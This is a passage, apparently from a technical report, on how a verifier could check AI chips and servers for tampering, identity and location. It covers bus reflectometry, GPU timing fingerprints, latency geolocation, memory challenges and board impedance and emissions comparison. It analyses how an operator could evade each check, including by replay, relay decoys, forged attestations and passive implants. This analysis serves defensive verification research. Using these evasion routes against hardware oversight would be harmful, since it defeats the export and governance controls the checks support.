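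Laboratory reflectometers are too bulky to put inside a processor, so Xu and colleagues designed a small circuit that works while the bus carries normal traffic. It uses the data signals as pulses and needs only a comparator, which outputs 1 if the echo is above a reference voltage and 0 if it is below. Electrical noise makes the output vary, and the echo's voltage can be calculated from the share of 1s. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 millivolt, an echo 0.1 millivolts above the reference produces a 1 about 54% of the time instead of 50%. After 10,000 repetitions, the measured share is typically within half a percentage point of the true share, which is enough to detect an echo ten times weaker than the noise. The circuit shifts the moment of measurement by 11.16 picoseconds at a time, so its readings are about 0.84 mm apart along the wire.

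### Six wires on a test board

Xu and colleagues tested DIVOT on a custom circuit board with six wires, each 25 cm long, connected to a programmable chip. They measured the wires 8,192 times and compared each wire's pattern with its own earlier pattern and with those of the other five.

The reported equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the system rejects the right wire as often as it accepts a wrong one, was below 0.06% at room temperature. At that threshold, the system detects at least 99.94% of substituted wires and raises false alarms for at most 0.06% of correct ones. The error rate rose to 0.14% when the temperature varied between 23 and 75 °C, and to 0.27% when the board was vibrated. Running a fast digital circuit nearby did not change the rate.

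These rates are for telling wires apart, not for detecting an implant. Six wires make only 15 pairs, so thousands of repeated measurements provide a lot of information about noise but much less about how similar two wires in a large population might be.

The researchers also tried three kinds of tampering. They replaced the chip at the end of a wire with another of the same model, soldered on a tapping wire, and held a magnetic probe close to a wire without touching it. Each visibly changed the echo. The magnetic probe changed it least, and a threshold low enough to detect the probe also detected the other two. The soldered tap left a large change even after they removed it. They show example signals from these tests but give no detection or false-alarm rates.

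Other researchers measured the same physical change in different ways. *Runtime Detection of Probing/Tampering on Interconnecting Buses* describes a circuit that looks for small shifts in the timing of outgoing signals during normal operation. Another method deliberately mistimes writes to memory and counts the resulting errors. It can detect an interposer between a memory chip and a test board, but the whole system has to stop during the check.

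None of this work used the Battering RAM, WireTap or TEE.fail interposers, and nobody seems to have published a test of any bus-monitoring method against them. Detection is plausible because an interposer with its own connectors ought to disturb the signal more than a contactless magnetic probe. But a server's memory bus has many wires, sockets that produce their own echoes, and signals much faster than the test board's 156.25 MHz. Wei and Yang (2022), in *SaTC:CORE*, present the detection circuit as something designers could integrate into DDR4, not as part of a product.

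### From the test board to a cluster

A verifier would have to monitor every memory channel in a server, because the operator chooses which one to tap. The TEE.fail equipment tapped only one, on a type of server with at least 16. If the verifier checked one wire per channel every hour across 10,000 such servers, a false-alarm rate of 0.06% per check would produce at least 96 false alarms an hour.

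Repeating a DIVOT measurement, which takes no more than 50 microseconds, would quickly remove random errors but not those with a persistent cause, such as heat or vibration. Xu and colleagues expected monitoring several wires at once to reduce errors sharply, but they had not tested this.

The verifier could not add DIVOT to an existing server either. The design puts a measuring circuit in the processor and another in the memory module, so both manufacturers would have to cooperate. When the processor's circuit finds a mismatch, the processor stops normal memory operations, which could block an attack before the attacker obtains a key.

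That protection depends on who records the reference. Xu and colleagues allow recording it either at the factory or when the user installs the machine. An operator who fitted an interposer before installation would make it part of the accepted pattern, and could try again whenever a failed memory module had to be replaced.

The monitoring result also has to reach the verifier without being forged. If the processor reported a clean bus in its attestation, an operator who had already extracted the attestation key could forge that report too. Monitoring would therefore have to start before the operator first had unsupervised access to the server, and continue without interruption. A check that began after the operator had copied the key and removed the interposer would find nothing wrong with the bus.

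## Identifying a GPU by its manufacturing variation

An operator who has copied an attestation key can use it from any computer. A GPU's manufacturing irregularities should be harder to copy, because they are part of the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying GPUs by these irregularities instead of by keys. The verifier sends a program to the GPU and compares its output with output recorded from the same chip before it was sold. Because software on the suspect machine measures the physical differences and reports the result, the operator can interfere in ways that would not be possible if the verifier used its own probe.

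### Why two GPUs of the same model differ

Wires and transistors vary slightly from one chip to the next, so the same operation can take a little longer on one than on another. Chips of the same model can also differ in which parts are switched on. A GPU has blocks of circuits called streaming multiprocessors, which run parts of a program in parallel. A data-centre GPU has dozens of them, often more than a hundred, and manufacturers often switch off a few on each chip, usually because of defects.

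Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, measured how a multiprocessor's position affects the time it takes to fetch data from a shared cache (fast memory on the chip). They tested the L40's 142 working multiprocessors one at a time. A fetch took between 222 and 339 clock cycles, depending on which multiprocessor made the request and which part of the cache held the data. Repeating a measurement typically changed the result by less than 0.01 cycles.

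The researchers then ran the program on a second L40. The two chips had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but different multiprocessors were fast and slow on each. After they removed the difference in averages, the two maps still differed by a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles, about 2,000 times the measurement noise. A classifier told the chips apart every time.

The experiment compared only two chips, which ran different driver versions, so some of the difference between them may not come from the hardware. Alpay and Başaran link the difference to which multiprocessors are switched off, since the full design has 144 and the L40 uses 142. There are 10,296 possible pairs of switched-off multiprocessors. If nothing else distinguished the chips, each GPU in a fleet of 10,000 would share its pattern with about one other on average. A verifier would need to know how much of the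 fingerprint comes from finer variation, which a test of two chips cannot show.

### A race on a shared counter

Tee and Happel's program uses the order in which multiprocessors finish. The program refines a method Hohentanner and colleagues published in 2025. A counter in the GPU's memory starts at zero, and all the multiprocessors try to add 1 to it at about the same time. The hardware handles the additions one at a time and returns to each multiprocessor the counter's value just before its addition. On an H200, which has 132 multiprocessors, the first to arrive gets 0 and the last gets 131.

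Over many rounds, some multiprocessors tend to beat others, and these tendencies differ from chip to chip. The fingerprint is the list of all the values the multiprocessors received. Unequal distances across the chip, like those in the L40, may explain part of the pattern, but Tee and Happel improved the program mainly by trial and error, without understanding the mechanism in detail.

To stop the operator from replaying an old answer, the verifier sends a new seed as a challenge. The seed is a number that controls the program's pseudorandom choices, including which thread (a single stream of instructions) competes for each multiprocessor in each round and how long it waits before trying. Tee and Happel tested 16 seeds on eight GPUs and found that different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

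Before the sale, the verifier runs the program on each GPU with a set of secret seeds and stores the results. Later it sends one of those seeds and compares the new fingerprint *x* with a stored one *y* by adding up the differences between their entries:

*D*(*x*, *y*) = |*x*₁ − *y*₁| + |*x*₂ − *y*₂| + … + |*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ|.

The stored fingerprint with the smallest distance is the best match.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 H200 GPUs rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, giving 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight of each ten runs to register the GPU and the other two as later checks, then combined the results of the possible splits. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Runs on the same GPU were usually very similar, but occasionally one was quite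 different. Using the better match of two runs raised the accuracy to 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%.

### From 24 GPUs to a fleet

A verifier's task is harder than finding the closest of 24 records, because an unregistered 25th GPU would also have a closest record. The verifier therefore needs a threshold for rejecting matches. Tee and Happel plot the distances but do not set a threshold or report detection and false-alarm rates. Using the better of two runs also gives a substitute GPU two chances to pass.

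The 100% result does not rule out many errors in a large fleet. Its interval extends down to 98.5%, and if 1.5% of paired checks failed on genuine GPUs, checking 10,000 GPUs every hour would produce 150 false alarms an hour. The interval also does not show whether GPUs outside the sample look alike.

Tee and Happel did not test whether fingerprints survive ageing, transport, power cycling or large temperature changes, and they did not try to imitate a GPU. They expect a larger fleet to need more fingerprints per GPU, both at registration and at each check.

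*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a website could recognise a visitor's computer by its GPU. A script drew a set of points, gave one or more of them a slow calculation, and timed the drawing. By changing which points were slow, it compared the speeds of different units in the GPU. In a laboratory test on ten identical desktop computers with NVIDIA graphics cards, the method picked the right one 95.8% of the time, but it was much less accurate outside the laboratory.

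Laor and colleagues also checked that the signal came from the chip. They swapped the hard drives of two identical computers with graphics built into the processor, which did not affect the classifier. When they swapped the processors, the classifier's labels followed them. In another test, on 21 computers over 24 days, accuracy in the Chrome browser declined slightly.

They then collected data from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. In one test on part of this data, with ten earlier recordings of each device, the closest match was correct only 9.2% of the time. That is far better than the 0.05% expected from guessing, but far too low to show whether someone has swapped a particular machine. A data centre is more controlled than thousands of home computers, and a verifier's program would have more direct access to the GPU than a web page does, but the 98.8% result among 24 GPUs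 may still not hold for 10,000.

Registration takes time too. The verifier can use each seed only once per GPU, and Tee and Happel's test used eight registration runs per seed. Hourly checks for five years would need 43,800 seeds, and registering them would take nearly 12 days of continuous running on each GPU before its sale. Daily checks would need about 12 hours. Registering GPUs already in a cluster would be too late to reveal earlier swaps.

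### Replay, simulation and relay

An operator with a GPU can run any number of seeds on it and store the answers to replay later. Each seed takes 2.9 seconds, so a single GPU would need almost 400 years to run all 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit seed. Replay is therefore impractical unless the operator can guess which seeds the verifier registered. If the verifier's database leaked, the operator could answer every challenge without the GPU.

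Tee and Happel want the race to work as a physical unclonable function (PUF), a physical object whose responses to challenges depend on random variation that is hard to copy. Other researchers have built PUFs from radio reflections. But a race inside a chip might be predictable to someone who has measured the chip carefully. On the L40, a model with two numbers for each multiprocessor and two for each cache location reproduces 98% of the variation in fetch times. If similar distances decide most of the races on an H200, an operator might be able to calculate the winners without a database.

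Tee and Happel say that finding out would take repeated rounds of attack and redesign, and that knowledge of NVIDIA's internal designs would help. They also suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an operator who has defeated the known ones still risks facing an unfamiliar one. The verifier would have to run those programs during registration and keep them secret until it used them.

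In a relay attack, the operator moves the GPU and leaves a decoy in its place. The decoy can be a cheap computer that forwards each challenge to the GPU and sends back the answer. The fingerprint and any signature from the chip's key are then genuine, so only the extra time the messages spend travelling can reveal the move.

### Locating a chip by delay

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. A landmark, a server whose position the verifier knows, sends a challenge and measures the time *t* until the answer returns. Over fibre, the chip can be no further away than

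*d* = ½ × *t* × 200 km per millisecond,

or 100 km for each millisecond of the round trip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining the distances from several landmarks to estimate a position.

The method is fairly cheap because it needs no new equipment at the data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises work by Brass and Aarne, who estimated that several dozen landmarks would be enough and that setup and maintenance would cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100 GPUs.

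A fast answer is good evidence that something near the landmark sent it, but a slow answer is ambiguous because networks can be congested and an operator can delay an answer on purpose. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) also discusses fast private links and compromised landmarks as ways to evade the check. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes, so the verifier has to accept some extra delay. If answers from a site 300 km away usually take 6 ms instead of the minimum 3 ms, an operator with a direct private fibre could move the chip another 300 km away and still answer in 6 ms.

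Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method as highly effective compared with other near-term checks, partly because a check can be useful even if it can be evaded. They note that the method gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

Accuracy depends mostly on the landmarks. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timings between a rented machine in Sofia and 30 landmarks showed only that the machine was within 3,168 km of the most useful one. They ruled out nine of the 11 false locations tested. For another machine, with a B200 GPU, the researchers used 169 public measurement probes around the world and discarded one that reported an impossibly short time. The rest placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The closest probe measured a round trip of 0.79 ms, which corresponds to at most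 79 km. Even this result could not distinguish two buildings in the same city.

According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, US congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act, which had not yet become law, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. That same week, NVIDIA said it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service described earlier, to verify their chips' identity and location. The service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

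### Combining identity and distance

Tee and Happel want to check a GPU's identity and distance together by requiring an answer that matches the GPU's fingerprint and arrives on time. This is difficult because the landmark measures the program's running time plus the travel time, and the running time is far longer.

A run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of 1% is 29 ms. In that time a signal can travel 2,900 km through fibre and back, farther than from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise that an inconsistent running time could hide a move, but they do not report how much theirs varies. To keep the uncertainty below 100 km, the verifier would have to predict the running time to within 1 ms, or about 0.03%.

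Averaging many runs would reduce the error from random variation. If runs vary by 29 ms at random, the average of 100 runs is typically off by 2.9 ms, or 290 km, and the check takes nearly five minutes. But averaging does not help if the operator makes every run faster, for example by raising the GPU's clock speed or improving the program. A run that finishes 5% sooner saves 145 ms, enough to hide a move of 14,500 km.

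The race could therefore show that a particular GPU still exists and is available to the operator, provided that nobody can simulate it. It cannot yet show that the GPU is in the declared country. Splitting the check into a fast signed reply to measure distance and a slow fingerprint to confirm identity would not solve this, because a decoy with a copied key could send the signed reply while the real GPU produced the fingerprint from far away.

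A faster fingerprint would make it harder to move a GPU undetected. At the shortest setting that Alpay and Başaran tried, the timed fetches take about 0.12 ms per multiprocessor, or 16 ms for all 142 in turn. A 1% variation in 16 ms could hide a move of only 16 km. However, the map of fetch times stays the same between checks, so an operator could measure it once and have a decoy return the stored numbers with a little noise added. Choosing different cache locations each time would not help much, because the simple model of the L40 predicts most of the values.

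To make a topology certificate, a customer who rents a GPU measures a map of this kind, combines a summary of the results with the network timings, and protects the record with cryptographic hashes. The map was very stable on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. During six hours of heavy load, every later map had a correlation above 0.999 with the first. The evidence that maps differ between chips is much weaker. The researchers compared the RTX 5090 with only one other chip, an RTX PRO 6000, and the classifier separated them perfectly. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 multiprocessors, so counting the multiprocessors would also have separated them.

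A related test in the same study can catch a provider who substitutes a cheaper GPU model. The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, and fetching data from the far piece took 30 cycles longer, while the older V100 showed no such division.

The measurements do not establish that the fingerprint prevents relays, although the researchers argue that it does because a proxy would not have the right map. The probes timed replies from a network port on the host computer, not from the GPU, and the GPU's map arrived separately. A host at the declared site could answer the probes while a GPU elsewhere supplied the map, or the host could supply a stored copy itself. The hashes would make later changes to the record detectable, but would not establish whether the GPU and the network port were in the same building. The method is more useful to a customer whose provider has quietly substituted another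 GPU than to a verifier dealing with an operator who is prepared to forge data.

### Challenges that fill the GPU's memory

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, give the GPU work that needs a lot of computing power or memory and measure how long the answer takes. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late. This method does not try to recognise individual chips.

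Three of their four challenges are calculations. In one, the GPU searches for a number whose hash meets a condition. In another, it performs a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the previous result. A third uses large matrix multiplications, which occupy the same circuits as AI models. The search time depends on luck and follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so a verifier would need about 100 answers to estimate the average to within roughly 10%. The time taken by the squarings is much more predictable.

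The fourth challenge tests memory. The verifier fills much of the GPU's memory with a block of random data, which the operator cannot compress. At an unpredictable moment, it sends fresh random numbers that the GPU must combine with data from many locations in the block. If the operator has moved the block to the server's main memory to make room for other work, the GPU must fetch the data over a slower connection. Monfared and colleagues tried this with a 60 GB block on an H100. Answers took over 350 ms longer when the block was in main memory, and the two sets of times were easy to distinguish.

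Monfared and colleagues also ran AI models alongside the challenge. A model with 72 billion parameters pushed part of the block out of the GPU's memory, and the answers slowed visibly. The challenge itself used little power and barely slowed the models that still fitted in memory. Its main drawback is the memory it occupies, since an H100 has only 80 GB. They did not set formal thresholds or measure false-alarm and detection rates.

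A correct and timely answer shows that some GPU with enough fast memory was holding the data and was free to do the work, but not which GPU. Small rounding differences in calculations can identify the GPU model, and Monfared and colleagues propose including them in the challenge, but they accept that another GPU of the same model could answer instead. The answer also reveals little about the GPU's location. If the verifier set its time limit halfway between the fast and slow cases, a GPU with the block in its own memory would have about 175 ms to spare. A signal could travel 17,500 km and back in that time, so the GPU could be in almost any country.

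The same test could help a verifier count GPUs. The verifier could put a different 60 GB block on each of 10,000 declared H100s and challenge all of them at once. One H100 cannot hold two blocks, so the operator would need about 10,000 real GPUs, with a total of 600 TB of fast memory in use. The count could include GPUs in another building, and it would miss undeclared ones.

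## Comparing a circuit board with a known-good one

A GPU can pass identity and memory tests even if someone has altered the board it sits on. To find the alteration, a verifier can measure the board and compare the results with those from a board known to be genuine. One method measures the impedance of the board's power wiring. The other records the radio-frequency energy the server emits while it runs a fixed program. Both methods work without opening a chip, but they need a reference that the verifier has good reason to trust.

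### Why an added part changes the impedance

A server board supplies its chips with power at several voltages. Its power-delivery network consists of regulators that convert the incoming power, metal layers that carry it to the chips, and capacitors near the chips that smooth out sudden changes in demand. An added chip usually has to connect to this network to get power.

The network's impedance depends on frequency. A real capacitor has some resistance *R* and inductance *L* as well as its capacitance *C*, so at frequency *f* the size of its impedance is

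|*Z*| = √(*R*² + (2π*fL* − 1/(2π*fC*))²).

The capacitance dominates at low frequencies and the inductance at high ones. They cancel at the resonant frequency,

*f*₀ = 1 ÷ (2π√(*LC*)),

where the impedance drops to *R*. A board has many capacitors of different sizes, so a graph of its impedance against frequency has many peaks and dips. Regulators and large capacitors shape the low-frequency end. At very high frequencies, according to *ChipletQuake* (2025), most of the impedance comes from structures inside the chips and their packages.

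A small chip attached to a board's power delivery network adds its own resonance. In *PDNPulse*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) modelled a microcontroller (a simple computer on one chip) as 0.9 nanofarads, 21 nanohenries and 3 ohms, which gives a resonance at about 37 MHz. When they connected the real chip to a test board, a dip appeared at about 30 MHz.

Zhu and colleagues measured the board's impedance with a vector network analyser, which sends a sine wave into the board at one frequency after another and records how much of it comes back or reaches a second probe. They swept from 300 kHz to 3 GHz with the board switched off, using probes they built for about $20 each. Measuring at *n* points gave them *n*(*n* + 1)/2 curves, one for each point and one for each pair of points.

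One way to compare two boards is to calculate the Fréchet distance between their curves. Imagine a person walking along one curve and a dog along the other, with neither allowed to turn back. The distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. One suggested threshold is the average distance between genuine boards plus three standard deviations.

### Perfect scores on a few boards

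Zhu and colleagues tried the method on several commercial designs. The PYNQ boards in the table carry a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can configure.

| Board | Genuine | Altered or substitute | What differed | Could one threshold separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arduino Due, a small controller board | 5 | 5 | Three added circuits | Yes |
| PYNQ-Z1 | 3 | 2 | A recycled FPGA | Yes |
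| PYNQ-Z2 | 3 | 2 | A recycled FPGA | No |
| MSI desktop motherboard | 4 | 3 | One transistor of another model | Yes |
| Intel network card | 3 | 3 | Counterfeit cards with cheaper parts | Yes |
| Arduino Uno, a small controller board | 13 | 26 | Boards of the same design from other companies | Yes |

The samples are too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. If a check raises no false alarms on five genuine boards, the true rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. A verifier would need to test about 3,000 genuine boards without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1%. In most of these tests, Zhu and colleagues showed that some threshold would separate the two groups, which is easier than choosing a threshold in advance and applying it to new boards.

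Accuracy depends heavily on where the board is measured. On the Arduino Due, measuring at a single point gave between 62% and 91% accuracy, depending on the point, while every set of four points gave 100%. An attacker can exploit this by placing an implant beside a capacitor, whose low impedance masks it. In a simulation of this, measuring at any single point other than the implant's location gave at most 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Measuring between two points on either side of the implant worked better, but accuracy fell as the points moved further apart, and fell again when the number of capacitors was doubled.

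### A sensor inside the chip

A network analyser needs probes on the board, and Zhu and colleagues used it with the machine switched off. In *ImpedanceVerif*, Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2023) built a similar instrument from an FPGA's ordinary circuits, so that a running board can measure its own power supply.

Part of the chip wastes power on purpose, switching on and off at a chosen frequency. Elsewhere on the chip a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that runs more slowly when the voltage falls, measures the resulting drop. The impedance at that frequency is roughly

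|*Z*| ≈ Δ*V* ÷ Δ*I*,

the change in voltage divided by the change in current. If an extra 0.5 A slows the oscillator by 1% on a 1 V supply, the voltage has dropped by about 10 millivolts and the impedance is about 20 milliohms. The instrument repeats this at 152 frequencies between 100 Hz and 588 MHz, which takes a few seconds.

Mosavirik and colleagues scanned development boards before and after tampering with them. Two sets of scans of one untouched board, taken on different days, differed by at most 1.67 milliohms. Removing three capacitors shifted the curve by up to 3.83 milliohms, and removing eight smaller ones by 5.95. Adding a resistor of the kind used to spy on a chip's power consumption shifted it by 52 milliohms. A magnetic probe held near the chip without touching it shifted the curve by 13.65 milliohms.

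One threshold separated every kind of tampering they analysed this way from the untouched board, but they chose that threshold after seeing the results. They also compared each board only with its own earlier measurements. They noticed differences between untouched boards but measured too few boards to say how large such differences usually are.

The sensor covers only the power supply it is connected to. On the test board, the FPGA's core and its input and output pins have separate supplies, so a sensor on the core supply would miss a change on the other. Temperature also complicates the comparison, so Mosavirik and colleagues recommend recording references at several temperatures. In *BackMon*, Mosavirik and Tajik (2024) ran a sensor of this kind on a newer chip in a system with several circuit boards, at different temperatures. They report that it detected the tampering needed to expose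 the back of the chip, which alters the chip's own package rather than a distant part of the system.

Designing the circuit costs a one-off $2,000 per FPGA family, so a verifier's main obstacle is trusting the sensor. *ImpedanceVerif* assumes that the attacker cannot alter the sensor, but a cluster's operator may be able to load a different design into the FPGA that always returns the old curve. Servers without an FPGA would need a new chip design.

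### Working out which part changed

A shifted curve shows that something on the board is different, but a technician still has to find it. *There's Waldo* (2025) tries to identify the altered component from the curve. The researchers tampered with boards in various ways, measured their impedance and trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote on the answer. Its accuracy was 96.7%.

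They then calculated SHAP values, which show how much the impedance at each frequency contributed to the classifier's prediction. If the value at 20 MHz is large, for example, an investigator can look for parts that affect the impedance there. On the boards in *ImpedanceVerif*, removing 47-nanofarad capacitors changed the curve between about 4 and 60 MHz, while removing 470-nanofarad ones changed it below about 9 MHz. A change at 20 MHz would therefore suggest a missing 47-nanofarad capacitor, although it might not reveal which of several identical ones is missing.

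SHAP values explain the classifier's decision, which may not depend on the tampering. If the researchers had measured all the altered boards on a warmer day, the classifier could have learned to recognise the temperature, and the SHAP values would point to the frequencies that temperature affects most.

An accuracy of 96.7% also does not separate false alarms from missed tampering. If 3.3% of genuine boards failed, testing 10,000 genuine boards would produce 330 false alarms. A classifier trained on particular kinds of tampering has to assign an unfamiliar implant to one of its existing categories, possibly "genuine". A one-class model avoids this, but it cannot identify which part was altered.

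### Emissions under a fixed workload

A running chip emits weak radio waves as its currents change. The pattern depends on both the circuits and the program, so the verifier has to run the same program on the server and on the reference machine.

Oracle has patented several versions of this idea. Gross, Dhanekula and Lewis (2012), in *Detecting counterfeit electronic components using EMI telemetric fingerprints*, placed antennas close to the computer. A handheld antenna gives a different reading whenever its position or angle changes, which leads to false alarms and missed detections. Lewis, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting unwanted components in a computer system based on EMI fingerprints*, propose a device that plugs into a USB port, an expansion slot or a disk-drive bay, so it is in the same place every time.

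The procedure starts with a reference machine of the same type, certified to contain no unwanted parts. Software splits the reference machine's emissions into frequency bands, tracks the strength of each band over time, and keeps the bands that rise and fall together most closely. A model learns to predict each band from the others. During a check, the software compares the model's predictions with the suspect machine's emissions. A related patent by Gross, Dayringer and colleagues specifies a workload that varies as a sine wave.

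The last step in the 2021 patent is a sequential probability ratio test, which accumulates evidence with each measurement. If the verifier accepts a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a 1% chance of missing an implant, the test raises an alarm when the measurements are 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990 times as likely with an implant as without one. An implant that shifts each measurement by half the standard deviation of the noise would trigger the alarm after about 55 measurements on average. But a harmless difference between the two machines that shifts the measurements by the same amount would trigger it just as quickly.

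Choosing the bands in advance could also cause the software to miss an implant. The implant might emit mostly at a frequency where the reference machine is quiet, and nothing in the reference measurements would have led the software to keep that band.

Oracle's patent does not show that the method works, and Oracle does not seem to have published an experiment in which it found an altered server. Greene, Khan and colleagues describe a much more modest test, on a single development board, in *Heterogeneous IC Component Identification via EM Side-channels* (2024). They recorded emissions from the processor, the serial port and the Ethernet port while each ran its own test program. They held the probes behind the board because a heat sink covered the front. Each recording lasted three seconds, and software reduced its 24 million samples to 4,096 numbers. A neural network then sorted the recordings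 by component without a mistake.

That result shows that a processor and an Ethernet port running different programs emit different signals, but not that the method can distinguish a genuine processor from a counterfeit. Greene and colleagues also tested an anomaly detector, which was over 95% accurate once the loop size of some injected code exceeded 100. They changed only the software in that test.

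### Where a known-good board comes from

*SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), points out that trusted sample boards are often difficult to obtain. A verifier who gets one from the manufacturer, the obvious source, has to trust the factory and everyone who handles the board on the way. A government checking a rival's cluster may not want to trust a manufacturer from the rival's country.

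The verifier can instead choose a board at random, record its impedance and emissions, and then have technicians X-ray it, remove the components and compare everything with the design. This destroys the board, but the recordings remain usable as a reference. The reference is only as trustworthy as the inspection, since the technicians might not recognise an implant that looks like an ordinary component.

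*Parasitic Circus* (2024) replaces the physical known-good board with a simulation. The researchers calculated the expected signal from a trusted design file and compared it with measurements of real boards. They report that this reliably separated genuine boards from tampered or counterfeit ones. The verifier has to trust the design file, because if someone added an implant to it before production, the simulation would include the implant too.

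Comparing boards with one another fails if the whole batch carries the same implant, because all the boards match. If half the boards carry it, the measurements may fall into two groups, but they don't show which group is clean. The larger group isn't necessarily the clean one, because an attacker at the factory could have altered most of the boards. To find out, the verifier would have to take apart at least one board from each group.

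Comparison works best when tampering is rare and the altered board stands out. It can miss an implant that is on every board, because the reference board has it too. Taking apart a single randomly chosen board can expose an implant that widespread, but if only one board in a thousand has it, even 100 teardowns would have less than a 10% chance of including one. Using both methods therefore covers more cases than using either alone. Checks on what a GPU is computing have the same weakness as board comparison if someone corrupts the recordings of declared work that serve as the reference.

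### Honest differences between boards

Ordinary production changes can look like tampering. The MSI motherboards in the table were all genuine, but they came from two production lines that used different models of one transistor. Zhu and colleagues treated one line as counterfeit for the experiment. When they swapped the transistors, the curves swapped too. The test showed that the method can detect a single substituted component, but a verifier whose reference came from one line would reject every motherboard from the other.

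The PYNQ-Z2 boards were harder to classify. Two of the genuine boards had FPGAs made in the 33rd week of 2020, and the third had one from the 21st week. In the measurements, the third board differed more from the other two than one of those two did from a board with a recycled chip. No single threshold could therefore accept all the genuine boards and reject all the altered ones.

Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping references for each batch and assigning a new board to the most similar group. In a test on 39 Arduino Uno boards, this was 100% accurate with three measuring points and four reference boards per group. Two of the four groups were batches from the same vendor that looked identical, and the researchers discovered the second batch only from the measurements. If a fleet of 10,000 servers came from 40 batches, four references per batch would require 160 trusted boards.

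Repairs may cause less trouble. Zhu and colleagues removed the FPGAs from all five PYNQ-Z1 boards, soldered them back and measured the boards again. The distances from the earlier curves were between 2.7 and 11.4, far below the threshold of about 100 that separated genuine boards from altered ones. Mosavirik and colleagues argue that even resoldering the same part leaves a detectable trace. Both could be right, because comparing a board with its own earlier record allows a stricter threshold. A verifier who keeps such records would have to decide whether each repair was legitimate.

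A board's emissions depend on the software it runs, as the injected-code test by Greene and colleagues demonstrated, so the verifier would probably need a new emissions reference after many firmware updates. This problem does not affect impedance measurements made on a switched-off board. An emission check can also miss an implant that stays idle during the test. Impedance is better suited to this case because it depends on the hardware present. *Silicon Echoes* uses this to look for altered circuits inside a chip without having to activate them.

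### From a motherboard to a GPU server

The desktop motherboard was the largest board in these tests, with hundreds of components and more than 30 separate power supplies. Zhu and colleagues measured one of those supplies at six points, which gave 21 curves. Measuring 30 supplies this way would take 630 curves, and a GPU server usually contains several boards.

Measuring through a connector could save some of that work. Zhu and colleagues plugged network cards into a motherboard, placed a probe on a power pin of the slot, and could still separate the genuine cards from the counterfeits. The difference was smaller than when they measured the cards directly, and they tested only three of each.

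The GPU's main power supply would be particularly difficult. Suppose a GPU draws 1,000 W at 0.8 V, or 1,250 A. If its voltage may change by no more than 24 millivolts when the current jumps by half that amount, the impedance has to stay below

0.024 V ÷ 625 A ≈ 0.04 milliohms.

The smallest shift reported in *ImpedanceVerif* was about 100 times larger than that whole impedance. If the microcontroller described earlier acts as a 3-ohm resistor at its resonance, connecting it would lower a 0.2-ohm impedance by about 6% but a 0.04-milliohm impedance by only about 0.001%. The comparison is rough because a real supply's impedance rises at high frequencies.

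A small implant would more naturally run from one of the lower-current supplies for control chips than from that one. Zhu and colleagues' result is more relevant to these supplies, because they resemble the 3.3 V supply measured on the desktop motherboard. But the verifier doesn't know which supply an attacker chose, and a clean result on one is weak evidence about the others.

Nobody seems to have published such a test on a multi-GPU server. The results for small boards make it plausible that a verifier could find an added chip on a suitable supply, but we cannot derive a detection rate for a server from them. Harrison and colleagues found no comprehensive studies of how manufacturing and environmental variation affect tamper detection. Most researchers test their methods on their own examples, so published accuracies are hard to compare.

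Labour limits the use of external probes. At an hour per server, checking 10,000 servers would take five technicians about 50 weeks, with each server switched off during its check. The method is better suited to inspecting boards before installation or spot checks on servers the verifier chooses at random.

### Implants that barely affect either signal

Zhu and colleagues considered attackers who avoid the power-delivery network. An implant could run on a battery, but most commercial batteries are more than 6 mm across and might be visible. It could also collect energy from light or radio waves, which usually takes a fairly large component, or from a data line, which might disturb the signal. They knew of no reported attacks that used these methods.

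A passive implant needs no power. For example, a tap made only of wires and resistors could carry a copy of a signal to equipment outside the server. It would emit little of its own and might leave the power network almost unchanged. Zhu and colleagues consider such attacks limited and leave changes to signal wires to other tests. That exclusion matters in a cluster because the memory attacks described earlier tapped or redirected signals. Reflectometry on the memory lines checks for such a tap more directly.

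A verifier can find the smallest implant the check can reliably detect by adding known components to a genuine board, using smaller and smaller ones until detection becomes unreliable. If the check reliably detects an added 10 picofarads at one place on the board but not 1 picofarad, a clean result rules out only the larger implant, and only at that place. The verifier would have to repeat the trial at other places, including beside large capacitors.

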